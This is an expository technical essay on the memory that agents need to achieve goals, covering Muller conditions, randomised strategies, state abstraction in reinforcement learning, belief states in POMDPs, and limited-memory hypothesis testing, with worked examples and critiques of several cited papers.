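Some goals never end, such as patrolling a building. One general way to express them is a Muller condition, which lists the acceptable sets of places for the agent to visit infinitely often. For each such condition, *How Much Memory is Needed to Win Infinite Games?* (Dziembowski, Jurdziński and Walukiewicz, 1997) gives the smallest number of memory states that is enough for the agent to win every winnable game with that condition.

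The calculation uses a tree introduced by Wiesław Zielonka. The set of all places is at the top. Each acceptable set branches into its largest unacceptable subsets, and each unacceptable set branches into its largest acceptable ones. A branch ends when no subset has the opposite status. The set at the end of each branch gets the number 1. Every other set gets its number from the sets directly below it. An acceptable set gets the sum of their numbers, and an unacceptable set gets the largest of them.

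For a patrol that must keep returning to all k rooms, only the full set of rooms is acceptable. Below it are k unacceptable sets, each missing one room, so the agent needs k states, which it can use to store the room to visit next. A robot on the ring-shaped corridor needed no memory because the only way forward was to the next room, but the exact bound for a condition depends on the building that requires the most memory.

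*On the size of good-for-games Rabin automata* (2022) gives a less regular example with three places, a, b and c. The acceptable sets are {a, b}, {a, c} and {b}. The full set is unacceptable, and its largest acceptable subsets are {a, b} and {a, c}. The set {a, b} has one largest unacceptable subset, {a}, which gives 1. The set {a, c} has two, {a} and {c}, which gives 2. The full set takes the larger number, so the condition requires two states.

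Within an acceptable set, the agent has to keep moving so that it never gets stuck in one of the unacceptable subsets. It must store which one it is currently trying to leave, so the memory needed for each subset is summed. Within an unacceptable set, the maximum is enough because the agent settles into one acceptable part of the graph. It can see which part it is in, so it can reuse the same memory states in each.

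Dziembowski and colleagues also describe games on small graphs that require a factorial number of internal states. Each round, the opponent names one of n items and the agent replies with a number from 1 to n. The agent wins if the largest number it gives infinitely often equals the number of items that the opponent names infinitely often. The agent can win by keeping a list of the items, ordered by how recently the opponent named them. When the opponent names an item, the agent replies with the item's position and moves it to the front. If the opponent keeps naming only four of the items, those four eventually occupy the first four positions, and the one in fourth place stays there until the opponent names it. The agent therefore says "4" infinitely often and eventually stops saying anything higher.

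A list of n items has n! possible orders, and the paper proves that every winning strategy needs at least that many states. For ten items that is 3,628,800 states, or about 22 bits. The strategy is much simpler than you would expect from its number of states. Dziembowski and colleagues point out that it can be carried out by n small automata working in parallel, each storing one position in the list, and one more that coordinates them.

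Later work by Antonio Casares and others shows that the amount of memory needed also depends on what information is used to update it. Muller conditions often refer to coloured labels on places or moves. In *On the Minimisation of Transition-Based Rabin Automata* (2021), Casares showed that for some conditions, a memory updated using only the colours needs more states than one updated using the exact moves, and the gap can be exponential. In 2025, Casares and Ohlmann's *The Memory of ω-Regular and BC(Σ⁰₂) Objectives* extended the exact analysis to every goal about infinite sequences that a finite automaton can recognise. Before that, nobody knew whether an algorithm could determine the memory requirement for all such goals. The paper shows that deciding whether a given amount of memory is enough is in NP, which means that when it is enough, a short certificate can confirm it. It also shows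 that if two goals require k₁ and k₂ states, and at least one of them doesn't depend on how the sequence begins, then the goal of achieving either one requires at most k₁ × k₂ states.

### Random moves in place of memory

The counts so far assume that the agent follows a deterministic rule. A robot patrolling the corridor can do without its direction bit if it tosses a coin to choose its direction in every room except the two at the ends, where it turns back. With probability 1, it visits every room infinitely often, but it takes much longer to cover the corridor. Starting from room 5 of ten, the robot with one bit needs 13 moves. The coin-tossing robot needs 101 on average, 20 to reach either end and 81 to go from there to the other.

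*Trading memory for randomness* (Chatterjee, De Alfaro and Henzinger, 2004) shows that if the agent faces only chance and no opponent, a randomised strategy without memory can be optimal for any Muller condition. The agent heads for a region where it can stay and whose places form an acceptable set. It then chooses at random among the moves that keep it there, so it keeps returning to every place in the region.

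Against an opponent, Chatterjee and colleagues' guarantee covers conditions that are upward-closed, meaning that adding places to an acceptable set always leaves it acceptable. Patrolling is upward-closed because visiting an extra room does no harm, but "keep returning to room 1 but eventually stay out of room 2" is not. The guarantee is success with probability 1, which is slightly weaker than success in every possible run, because a coin could in principle send the robot back and forth between two rooms forever, although the probability of this is zero.

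For other conditions, randomness may save some of the memory. Horn (2009), in *Random Fruits on the Zielonka Tree*, finds the exact amount by changing one rule of the tree calculation: branches that end directly below the same acceptable set now count as one in total. The patrol of k rooms then needs one state instead of k, and Horn's running example needs two instead of four. Horn also proves that, for every Muller condition, at least one of the two players saves no memory by randomising.

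Horn's strategies randomise both their moves and their memory updates. *How do we remember the past in randomised strategies?* (2010) points out that no one had proved or refuted that strategies with random moves but deterministic memory updates could reduce memory by the same amount.

Randomness can't replace the memory needed to stop at the right time. If a robot without memory ever stops in room 5, it must have some probability p of stopping whenever it is there. When it starts in room 5, it stops immediately with probability p, leaving the other nine rooms uninspected. Making p smaller reduces that risk but keeps the robot wandering longer after it has finished inspecting.

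## When a high-level property needs low-level memory

A yes-or-no property such as "most of the lamps are on" takes one bit to store, however many lamps there are. An agent needs only that bit if it can keep the bit up to date without knowing anything about individual lamps. Otherwise, it has to store some of the lower-level detail, and sometimes all of it.

### Closed properties

Suppose an input a changes the detailed state of the world from x to f(x, a). A property g is closed if its next value depends only on its present value and the input. Formally, there must be a rule F such that

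g(f(x, a)) = F(g(x), a)

for every state x and input a. An agent that observes every input and knows the starting value can then store g(x) alone and apply F at each step.

For example, suppose there are n lamps, all off at the start, and each has a button that toggles it between on and off. The agent can't see the lamps. It only receives messages of the form "lamp i was switched", which don't include whether the lamp is now on or off. After each message, it must report whether the lamps have some property.

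"An even number of lamps are on" is closed, because every switch changes the number by one, but "more than half of the lamps are on" is not closed. If 11 of 20 lamps are on, the next switch ends the majority if it turns a lamp off and preserves it if it turns one on. To tell which happened, the agent must know whether the lamp named in the message was on. Storing the number of lit lamps doesn't help, because the agent wouldn't know whether to add one or subtract one.

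### Two states or a million

Suppose two histories leave different lamps on, and let D be the set of lamps that are on after exactly one of them. Any further message switches the same lamp in both cases, so D never changes. Further messages can bring the first case to any configuration, and the second will then differ from it in exactly the lamps in D. By the Myhill–Nerode argument, the two histories can share a state only if switching all the lamps in D together leaves the property unchanged, whichever lamps are on.

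**An even number of lamps on.** Switching every lamp in D changes the answer if D contains an odd number of lamps and preserves it otherwise. Two histories can therefore share a state exactly when the numbers of lamps they leave on are both even or both odd, so the agent needs two states, or one bit.

**More than half on.** For any D with at least one lamp, the difference matters in the configuration where the only lamps on are all those in D and n/2 of the lamps outside D (rounded down), or all of the lamps outside D if there are fewer. More than half of all the lamps are then on, but at most half would be if the lamps in D were off. If the lamps are already in this configuration, two messages about the same lamp leave them there and force another report. No two configurations can share a state, so the agent needs 2ⁿ states, which is enough to store which lamps are on. For n = 20, that is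 1,048,576 states, or 20 bits.

With three lamps, one more message is enough to tell all eight configurations apart. The table shows whether a majority is on after each possible message.

| Lamps on now | After lamp 1 switches | After lamp 2 switches | After lamp 3 switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | No |
| 1 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 1 and 2 | No | No | Yes |
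| 1 and 3 | No | Yes | No |
| 2 and 3 | Yes | No | No |
| All | Yes | Yes | Yes |

No two rows are the same, so an agent that used one state for two of these configurations would get some next report wrong.

Closed properties are rare in this setting. If a property is closed, switching lamp i either always changes the answer or never does, because switching it again must restore the original answer. The closed yes-or-no properties are therefore exactly those of the form "an even number of lamps in this set are on" or "an odd number of lamps in this set are on", for some fixed set. They include "lamp 3 is on", where the set contains only lamp 3, and the properties that are always true or always false. For three lamps, 16 of the 256 yes-or-no properties are closed. "Every lamp is on" is not closed, and it also needs 2ⁿ states.

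As with the robot in the corridor, achieving the goal can take far less memory than checking it. If the agent alone can press the buttons, it can switch on lamps 1 to 11 in order and stop, which leaves a majority of the 20 lamps on. It needs at most 12 states to keep track of its progress.

### Seeing more, or accepting errors

If the agent can see all the lamps when it reports, it needs only one state, because it doesn't have to store anything between reports. If k lamps are hidden, it needs 2ᵏ states, by the same argument applied to those lamps, so hiding five of the 20 requires 32 states. If it sees no lamps but each message says whether the lamp went on or off, the number of lit lamps becomes closed, and a count from 0 to 20 is enough.

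An agent also needs less memory if it is allowed to make errors. At a random moment in a long run of random switches, all configurations of 20 lamps are about equally likely. An agent with no memory that always reports "no" is right about 59 percent of the time. An agent that tracks ten of the lamps and makes the best guess about the rest is right about 77 percent of the time, and one that tracks 19 is right about 91 percent of the time. Other ways of using the same amount of memory might do better.

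The saving is much larger if the agent only has to be right when the result isn't close. Suppose there are a million lamps, and errors matter only when at least 60 percent or at most 40 percent of them are on. The designer picks 231 lamps at random before the run, and the agent tracks only those, reporting whether most of them are on. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, the chance of a wrong report at any given moment is at most e^(−2 × 231 × 0.1²), which is just under 1 percent. The agent needs 231 bits instead of a million, and 231 would also be enough for a billion lamps. The choice of lamps stays fixed during the run, so it counts as part of the parameters rather than the internal state. The guarantee fails if whoever presses the buttons knows which lamps the agent is tracking.

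### State abstraction in reinforcement learning

Researchers in reinforcement learning also group detailed states, mainly because a smaller model is easier to plan with. They usually work with a Markov decision process, in which the agent sees the current state, and that state and the chosen action determine the probabilities of the next state. Dean and Givan (1997), in *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, call a grouping homogeneous if, for each action, all states in a group have the same probability of moving to any given group. For a process without actions, mathematicians call this condition lumpability. A closed property satisfies the same condition in a world without chance, where each input leads to a single next state.

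If the states in each group also earn the same rewards, the grouping is a bisimulation. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* and later work call it a model-irrelevance abstraction, and *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State Abstraction* (2022) treats the two terms as equivalent.

A grouping can be lumpable without being closed for an agent that sees the inputs. Suppose each step switches one of the 20 lamps at random. If k lamps are lit, the number of lit lamps falls by one with probability k/20 and otherwise rises by one. These probabilities depend only on k, so the number of lit lamps is lumpable, and someone who only wants to forecast it can ignore which lamps are lit. But an agent that has to report the actual number must interpret messages about particular lamps, so it needs to store the state of every lamp. Whether most lamps are lit isn't even lumpable,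 because the next switch can end a majority of 11 lamps but not a majority of 20.

Dean and Givan adapted methods for minimising automata into an algorithm that finds the coarsest homogeneous refinement of any grouping. This is the homogeneous grouping with the fewest groups that never merges states the original grouping kept apart. They designed the algorithm to work on compact descriptions of the world, without listing every state. For the lamps, refining "even or odd" changes nothing, while refining "majority or not" splits the configurations until each is in its own group. If the world is deterministic and its starting state is known, the number of groups containing reachable states is the minimum number of states a Moore machine needs to report the property from the inputs alone.

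Much coarser groupings can be enough for choosing actions. Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, compared five kinds, from finest to coarsest:

- states with the same rewards and the same transitions between groups;
- states where each action has the same value under every policy;
- states where each action has the same value if the agent acts optimally afterwards;
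- states with the same best action and the same value for it;
- states with the same best action.

*Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* describes the 2006 list as covering all earlier proposals. If a grouping merges only states that share the same best action and the same value for that action, an optimal policy for the reduced problem is also optimal in the original. Grouping by best action alone can fail because it can merge states with very different values, which makes the reduced problem's value estimates wrong for actions that lead to those states.

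All five kinds assume that the agent can see the detailed state and work out which group that state belongs to at each step. Only the finest is closed by definition. "Majority or not" contains everything an agent needs to choose its report, so it is an excellent abstraction when the lamps are visible, but the agent can't keep it up to date when they are hidden.

Approximate groupings can be smaller still, but *Approximate Equivalence of Markov Decision Processes* (Even-Dar and Mansour, 2003) shows that finding the smallest model equivalent to a given one up to an error ε is NP-hard. Checking whether two models are exactly equivalent takes only polynomial time.

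Whether two states are equivalent also depends on what the agent can see. In *Equivalence Relations in Fully and Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Castro, Panangaden and Precup (2009) compared bisimulation with trace equivalence, which merges states if every sequence of actions gives the same probabilities for the observations that follow. They found that how the two relations compare depends on how much information is hidden from the agent and what kind.

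### Telic states

Some researchers make the abstraction depend on the agent's goal from the start. Amir, Langdon and Tiomkin (2024), in *Learning telic-controllable state representations*, define an experience as a finite sequence of observations and actions, and a goal as a ranking of probability distributions over experiences. Distributions with equal rank form one telic state (from the Greek *telos*, "purpose"). Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, give the example of walking to a park by one of six routes. All six belong to one telic state if you only want to reach the park, but if you also want coffee on the way, they split into routes that pass the café and routes that don't.

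Each policy produces a distribution over experiences, so policies belong to telic states too. In the 2024 paper, an agent treats two policies as equivalent if their probabilities of producing a desired kind of experience differ by at most ε. This rule doesn't always sort policies into separate groups. With ε = 0.1, a policy with a success probability of 0.58 is equivalent to one with 0.50 and one with 0.66, but those two aren't equivalent to each other. The paper's worked example avoids this problem by using fixed thresholds.

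The framework measures the complexity of a policy change by how far the new policy's behaviour departs from the old one's, using Kullback–Leibler divergence. A set of telic states is telic-controllable if the agent can reach each of them from its default policy in a finite number of policy changes, each with a divergence of at most δ. If the agent cannot reach one of them this way, it can refine its goal by adding an intermediate telic state closer to its default policy. This creates a tradeoff between granularity and policy complexity, because a finer set of telic states gives the agent more distinctions to make but smaller policy changes to learn.

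Amir and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated walker that starts at position 0 and takes 30 random steps along a line. Its policy sets the mean and standard deviation of each step, which are 0 and 1 by default. The goal is to finish between 1 and 3 and to avoid finishing between −3 and −1. The paper reports that with ε = 0.1 and δ = 1 bit per step, the walker can reach the preferred telic state in one change of policy. When the centre of the target moves from 2 to 2.5, the walker can no longer reach that state. The algorithm then adds an intermediate state, and a policy with a mean step of 1.37 makes the target reachable again.

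The example shows how the procedure works, but the reported numbers don't fit the paper's formulas. A mean step of 1.37 would carry the walker to about 41 after 30 steps, far past the target. Moving the target also doesn't put it out of reach. A mean step of 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.7 makes the walker about 11 percentage points more likely to finish in the shifted target than in the region it should avoid, and the change requires only about 0.15 bits per step.

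Telic states also don't measure run-time memory. The framework lets a policy depend on the entire history without counting the memory needed to store it, so a default policy that needs a million states has zero complexity. Sorting experiences by how well they satisfy a goal also doesn't determine what an agent must remember partway through one. The lamp agent's complete runs fall into two groups, those in which every report was right and those in which at least one was wrong, but the agent still needs 2ⁿ states to stay in the first group.

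The 2025 paper predicts, but does not test, that agents based on telic states would do well at tasks such as visiting a series of places in order, with a time limit between consecutive visits. It argues that a conventional state representation would generally need exponentially many states, with a variable for each place. But an agent that makes one attempt at a time needs to store only its position in the list and a single timer, so the number of states grows roughly as the number of places times the longest time limit.

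### Histories that a limited agent can't tell apart

Nixon (2026), in *The Myhill–Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction*, makes the abstraction depend on the agent's capacity instead of its goal. The world has known probabilities and finitely many states, which may be hidden, and the interaction lasts a fixed T steps. A probe is a controller with at most m internal nodes. It chooses each action based on its current node, then moves to another node based on what it observes. Two observation histories of the same length are equivalent if, for every probe in a chosen family, both histories give the same probabilities for all later observations.

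Merging equivalent histories produces a smaller model, called the quotient. Nixon proves that the quotient gives every probe in the family the same observation probabilities as the original world. No model built from histories can do this with fewer classes, and the quotient is unique apart from the names of its states. Adding probes to the family can split classes but never merge them.

Another theorem covers probes with a clock, which can change their rules between steps. The clock doesn't count towards the m nodes. If the objective depends only on the agent's observations and actions, each of these probes has exactly the same expected score in the quotient as in the original. If the objective depends on hidden facts, Nixon gives only an approximate guarantee, and describes it as vacuous for the standard rewards in Tiger, a common test problem.

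Nixon tested the theorem on small grid worlds and on Tiger, in which a tiger is behind one of two doors and the agent can listen for a hint or open a door at each step. The tests used clocked probes with one node, which have no memory apart from the clock and so follow a fixed list of actions. For objectives based on observations and actions, the best policy found in the quotient always scored as well as the best policy in the original. For ten steps of Tiger, finding the best policy took about 20 minutes through the quotient and about one second in the original.

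The quotient for ten steps of Tiger reduces 2,047 histories to 1,024 classes only by merging the complete histories. The 1,024 complete histories have no later observations to differ in, so they automatically form one class. Each of the other 1,023 histories has its own class. The clocked tests on grid worlds follow the same pattern.

Without a clock, the same ten steps give only 56 classes. A one-node probe must then repeat a single action, and sorting the incomplete histories by length and number of left hints, with one more class for the complete histories, gives exactly 56 classes. A clocked probe can listen at one step and open a door at the next, so the order of the hints matters too. The clock therefore increases the number of classes about eighteenfold, even though the probes still have only one node.

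The number of classes in the quotient is neither a lower nor an upper bound on the agent's memory. In Tiger, the quotient has 1,024 classes for agents that remember only the time. In the lamp example, the agent needs more states than the quotient has classes at any step. Suppose the lamp to switch is chosen at random, the messages are the observations and the reports are the actions. Past messages contain no information about which lamp will be next, so all histories of the same length are equivalent for every probe, and the quotient has one class per step. Nixon's theorem still holds, because the right report depends only on the messages, and each agent has the same expected score in the quotient as in the original. But the agent still has to work out its reports from the messages, and it needs 2ⁿ states to report the majority correctly every time over a long enough run. A model can therefore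 predict future observations as well as possible and still leave out everything the agent has to remember for its goal.

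## Facts the agent cannot currently see

An agent may also need memory because it cannot see everything about its current situation. For example, a sign at the start of a corridor might show which of two doors at the far end is locked. By the time a robot reaches the doors, it can no longer see the sign, so it needs to remember what the sign showed.

### Belief states

The standard model of this problem is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The world has a hidden state x. After each action a, it moves to a new state x′ with probability T(x′ | x, a), and the agent receives an observation o with probability Z(o | x′). If b(x) is the probability that the agent's belief state gives to x, the agent can update it at each step with Bayes' rule:

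b′(x′) ∝ Z(o | x′) Σₓ T(x′ | x, a) b(x),

where ∝ means that the agent rescales the results so that they sum to 1.

In Tiger, suppose each hint about which door hides the tiger is right 85 percent of the time. A hint of "left" multiplies the odds that the tiger is on the left by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7. From even odds, one such hint raises the probability to 85 percent and a second to 97 percent. A hint of "right" cancels a hint of "left", so the belief depends only on the difference between the numbers of "left" and "right" hints.

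A belief state is sufficient for optimal action because it fixes the probability of everything that can happen next under any plan. If two histories lead to the same belief, the same plans are best after both. The agent can also compute its next belief from the current one, so it doesn't need to store the history. If the goal depends on past events, the agent can keep a joint belief over the world's state and the goal automaton's state.

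An agent can sometimes act optimally without keeping a belief state. Suppose a key is equally likely to be in any of the six rooms on the ring, and the robot can see it only from inside the room. Each empty room changes the probabilities for the remaining rooms, but the policy "move on until you see the key" is optimal and needs no memory. If the robot also had to report, in each empty room, the probability that the next room holds the key, it would need five states, because the right answer rises from 1/5 to 1/4, 1/3, 1/2 and finally 1.

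Fox (2016) notes in *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* that the best memoryless policy can be arbitrarily worse than the best policy with memory, but in many real cases a memoryless policy is optimal or nearly optimal. So to prove that an agent needs memory, one has to show that hidden facts change what it should do.

### Two situations that call for different actions

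*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka et al., 2026) proves a result of this kind. The agent faces one of several hidden situations, fixed throughout an episode, and can see its goal and the rest of the world's state. Its memory can be any function of its history, and its action depends only on that memory and the goal.

The theorem concerns two situations that share a bottleneck, a state s† through which the agent has to pass in both. It has two conditions:

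- In each situation, every policy that is close enough to optimal is at s† at a given time t with probability at least ρ.
- For some goal, each situation has its own set of good actions at s†. The two sets have no action in common, and every good action is worth at least g more than any action outside its set.

Let γ be the discount factor, which shrinks the value of a reward for each step of delay, and let ε be the most regret the agent has in either situation. The theorem compares the distribution of the agent's memory at s† in the two situations. It uses total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. This distance is at least

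1 − η₁ − η₂, where η = ε / (ρ γᵗ g),

and each η uses the time t for its own situation.

Suppose ρ = 0.9, γ = 0.99, t = 10 in both situations, g = 0.5 and ε = 0.05. Then η is about 0.123, and the distance is at least about 0.75. If both situations were equally likely, someone who saw only the agent's memory at s† could therefore identify the situation at least 87 percent of the time. The lower bound on the distance falls to zero when the regret reaches about 0.2.

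The proof uses the loss from a wrong action at s†, which is at least g. After allowing for discounting and the chance of reaching s†, this limits the probability of a wrong action to η. In the example, the agent picks one of the first situation's good actions at least 87.7 percent of the time in that situation and at most 12.3 percent of the time in the second, where those actions are all wrong. Since the agent's memory determines its action probabilities, the memory distributions in the two situations must differ by at least the gap between these figures.

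With zero regret, the distance is 1, so the two situations never share a memory state. If k situations have non-overlapping sets of good actions for the same goal at the same bottleneck, the agent needs at least k memory states, or log₂ k bits. The Myhill–Nerode argument gives the same count for behaviour with no errors, and the new theorem also covers agents that make errors.

### The ForkWorld experiment

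Yamin and colleagues tested their ideas in ForkWorld, a small grid shaped like a T. The agent moves three cells along a corridor to a fork, where one three-cell arm leads up and another leads down. Its goal is either the upper end or the lower end. In the normal version, the actions "up" and "down" work as named, and in the swapped version they are reversed. The agent sees its position and its goal, but not the version. It earns 1 for reaching the correct end and loses 0.01 per move. The episode stops when the agent reaches either end or has made 50 moves.

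They trained six kinds of network for 5,000 episodes each, with eight random seeds per kind. They then fitted a probe, a simple classifier trained to identify the version from the network's internal activity at the fork.

| Agent | Success rate | Probe accuracy on later visits to the fork |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| Last three observations and the actions between them | 0.88 | 0.97 |
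| Recurrent, observations only | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| Recurrent, observations and actions | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| No memory, but told the version | 1.00 | Not reported |
| Recurrent, and told the version | 0.78 | Not reported |

On the first visit to the fork, probe accuracy was 0.48 for all four agents that weren't given the version, which is no better than chance. Nothing in the corridor depends on the version, so they had no information about it yet.

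The success rates partly reflect how well training worked. A memoryless agent that always tried the same action at the fork and kept going would succeed half the time, well above the observed 0.19. Yamin and colleagues attribute the shortfall to conflicting training signals at the fork, which often left the agent hovering there until time ran out. The recurrent network that was told the version reached only 0.78, so its failures can't be due to missing information.

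They also describe 50 percent as a ceiling for any memoryless agent. That is true of deterministic policies, but a memoryless agent that acts at random can exceed it if it has unlimited time. For example, if the goal is the upper end, the agent can choose "up" 90 percent of the time in the first cell of the lower arm and "down" 99 percent of the time in the second. At the fork and in the upper arm, it chooses each with equal probability. When it enters the lower arm, it usually turns back at the first cell in the normal version and at the second in the swapped version. It reaches the correct end about 77 percent of the time in the normal version and 80 percent in the swapped one.

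The probe results are weaker evidence than they look. The grid is deterministic, and so were the agents during testing, so the 200 test episodes for each combination of goal and version were copies of a single run. The probe therefore had at most four distinct runs per network, and copies of the same run appeared in both its training and test data. High accuracy shows that the activity differed between versions, but not that the network represents the version in a way that would carry over to new runs.

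The goal can also reveal the version. An agent that always tries "up" first, and corrects itself if that fails, returns to the fork only after a wrong first try. It therefore returns only in the swapped version if its goal is the upper end, and only in the normal version if its goal is the lower end. On a later visit, a probe could then predict the version using only the goal, which the agent can see.

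A second theorem in the paper shows that if an agent's memory is enough to estimate the values of a rich set of one-step goals, it is also enough to recover approximately what each action will do next. The theorem assumes that the memory supports those estimates and doesn't derive this from good performance. In ForkWorld, a decoder that used the recurrent network's memory to predict the next cell from the fork cut the error rate from 0.46 to 0.17 for the network that received only observations, and from 0.48 to 0.28 for the one that also received its past actions. The decoder made no difference for the memoryless network.

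### Does ForkWorld meet the theorem's conditions?

ForkWorld satisfies the theorem's conditions on the bottleneck, as Yamin and colleagues intended. But the theorem also assumes an agent with low regret in both versions, which is impossible in ForkWorld because the agent must guess at the fork which version it is in. The theorem measures regret against the best policy for each version, which is in effect chosen with the version already known.

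An agent that knows the version reaches the correct end in six moves, for a discounted score of about 0.892. One that guesses wrong loses two moves and scores about 0.855. An agent that guesses at random can keep its regret to about 0.019 in each version, and no agent can do better than that in both. This regret is too high for the theorem to apply. Waiting at the fork for one step lowers the score by only about 0.0195, so g can't be larger than that, and the theorem applies only if the regret is below about 0.0095.

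The theorem leads to the same conclusion. On the first visit to the fork, every agent's memory has the same distribution in both versions, so the distance is zero, which would be impossible if the regret were low enough. Later visits can't serve as the bottleneck, because an agent that knows the version passes the fork once and never returns. The theorem therefore doesn't predict the separation that the probes found on later visits, which arose because the agents had by then tried an arm and seen what happened.

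ForkWorld would be a proper test if the second corridor cell were red in the normal version and blue in the swapped one. An agent could then learn the version on its way to the fork and act optimally in both. To do so, it would have to carry one bit from the coloured cell to the fork, and the theorem would apply on the first visit.

### From memory to bets

Nayebi avoids this difficulty by comparing the agent's choices with the best ones possible given its history, so the agent isn't penalized for not knowing what it had no chance to learn. Nayebi has the agent bet on what it will observe instead of rewarding it for reaching places.

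A test consists of a fixed sequence of actions and a set of possible outcomes, such as "choose 'up' and arrive one cell higher". The agent bets for or against the outcome, the actions are then carried out, and it wins if its bet was right. Let p be the probability of the outcome given the history, and let the margin m be the distance between p and ½. The better bet wins with probability ½ + m and the worse one with probability ½ − m. If the agent makes the worse bet with probability w, its regret, as a share of the best achievable winning probability, is

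w × 4m / (1 + 2m).

With m = 0.25, for example, the better bet wins three-quarters of the time and the worse bet one-quarter, so always choosing the worse one loses two-thirds of the achievable value. An agent with low regret must therefore choose the better bet most of the time, except where the bets are close to even.

The theorem about memory follows by comparing pairs of histories that end in the same observation. Suppose that the agent's memory is the same after both, but that one history makes p at least ½ + m and the other makes it at most ½ − m. The agent must bet the same way after both, so its probabilities of making the worse bet add up to 1. Its average regret over the pair is then at least half of 4m / (1 + 2m). If a randomly drawn pair and test have this problem with probability A, the overall regret is at least

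A × 2m / (1 + 2m).

With m = 0.25 and an average regret of 0.02, A can't exceed 6 percent. Nayebi calls this a no-aliasing result, where aliasing means treating two different histories as the same. In ForkWorld, a bet on the effect of "up" has even odds on the first visit to the fork, so it places no requirement on the agent there. After the agent has tried an arm, the bet is sure to win or sure to lose, and the agent has to remember which.

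These bets don't force the agent to store its whole belief. In Nayebi's example, a hidden fact determines whether all future observations will be 0, which has probability r, or all will be 1. The best bet on each test is the same for any r above ½, so an agent can bet perfectly without distinguishing a belief of 0.6 from one of 0.9. To force that distinction, Nayebi adds bets in which the agent chooses between the test and a lottery with a known chance of winning. If there are K lotteries with evenly spaced chances of winning and the average regret is δ, an observer can recover p from the agent's choices with a mean squared error of at most 2δ + 1/(4K²). With ten lotteries and a regret of 0.005, the typical error is at most about 0.11.

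Nayebi also proves a counterpart to the theorem that the smallest automaton is unique. If two agents' regret approaches zero, the tests cover every distinction that matters, and neither agent stores any other distinctions, then their memories must be the same except for the names of the states.

These results all depend on which bets the agent faces. The robot looking for a key needs no memory for its own goal, but it needs five states once it must estimate where the key is. An agent with a single high-level goal faces only the bets that this goal implies, so it may need little internal state under Nayebi's theorems.

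### Accepting errors

An agent that doesn't have to be optimal can often use much less memory than storing an exact belief would require. In Tiger, suppose the reward is −1 for listening, +10 for opening the safe door, and −100 for opening the tiger's door, and that opening either door ends the game. The agent opens a door once the hints for one side outnumber the hints for the other by a set number. The table shows how that number affects the result.

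| Lead needed to open | States | Chance of the tiger's door | Average hints | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 15% | 1.0 | −7.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 3.0% | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.5% | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| 4 | 7 | 0.1% | 5.7 | 4.2 |

No policy does better than waiting for a lead of three, so five states are enough for optimal play, and three states provide most of the benefit.

In Tiger, the agent can stop when it is confident. Martin Hellman and Thomas Cover studied an agent that has to keep answering forever. Suppose a coin lands heads either 60 or 40 percent of the time, and after each toss the agent must name which kind of coin it is. With unlimited memory, its error rate would fall towards zero. Hellman and Cover showed in 1970 that with S states and a fixed rule, which may use randomness, the lowest long-run error rate is

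1 / (1 + √(Γ^(S−1))).

*Memory Constrained Adversarial Hypothesis Testing* (Managoli and Prabhakaran, 2026) defines Γ as the largest likelihood ratio that a single observation can give in favour of one hypothesis, multiplied by the largest it can give in favour of the other. For the coin, Γ is 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, so the error rate with S states is 1 / (1 + 1.5^(S−1)). Thirteen states, or 3.7 bits, are enough to bring the error rate below 1 percent. An exact tally of the lead over a million tosses would take about 21 bits.

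The machine that approaches this limit is a counter with S positions in a row. It moves up one position on heads and down one on tails, except that once it reaches either end, a toss in the other direction moves it back only with a small probability. It therefore spends almost all its time at the two ends. Each extra position multiplies the ratio of time at the correct end to time at the wrong end by 1.5. Lowering the probability of leaving the ends brings the error closer to the limit, but the counter takes longer to settle.

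Managoli and Prabhakaran extend the result to an adversary who can change the odds at every step, within fixed limits, after seeing all the machine's past states. A machine with S + 1 states can do at least as well against this adversary as the best S-state machine does against the hardest fixed pair of odds. The adversary therefore raises the number of states needed by at most one, whereas an opponent in the flower game could force the agent to keep a nearly complete checklist.

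Hellman and Cover's limit assumes that the agent has no clock. Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz (2023) explain in *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory* that if the agent's rule can depend on the time, three states are enough to make the error as small as desired. They call this result absurd and leave such machines out of their survey, because the clock is itself memory and its size grows with the logarithm of the number of observations. They also note that an agent with more states can often reach the same accuracy with fewer observations, but they know of no non-trivial problem for which anyone has fully worked out this trade-off.

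### Changing worlds and recent history

When the hidden fact changes, old evidence loses its value, and remembering more can make an agent perform worse. Halpern and Seeman (2016), in *Is state-dependent valuation more adaptive than simpler rules?*, simulated an animal that has to survive a winter of 500 steps. Food is either plentiful or sparse, and the animal can't see which. This condition has a 2 percent chance of switching at each step. At each step the animal forages in either a risky way, which is better when food is plentiful, or a safe way, which is better when it is sparse. Sometimes only one way is available.

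Halpern and Seeman compared four strategies. The first always chooses safe foraging when it can, which takes no memory. The second is a two-state automaton that switches to risky foraging after the risky option pays its maximum and back to safe foraging after it pays nothing. The third, which other researchers had proposed to explain animal behaviour, keeps a running estimate of each option's value. The fourth is an oracle that can see the hidden condition.

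| Strategy | Survival, original settings | Survival, safe option less rewarding |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | Almost 91% | About 70% |
| Two-state automaton | Over 85% | About 74% |
| Running estimates | Just below 80% | About 5% |
| Oracle | About 91% | About 86% |

Under the original settings, the hidden condition hardly matters, because safe foraging is good enough even when food is plentiful. A belief about it would change constantly and be almost useless, which is why extra states didn't help the automaton. When the safe option is less rewarding, one bit of memory raises survival by about four percentage points. The running estimates hold far more than one bit, but they respond too slowly when food becomes sparse. The remaining gap to the oracle doesn't measure missing memory, since no amount of memory would let an animal see the hidden condition.

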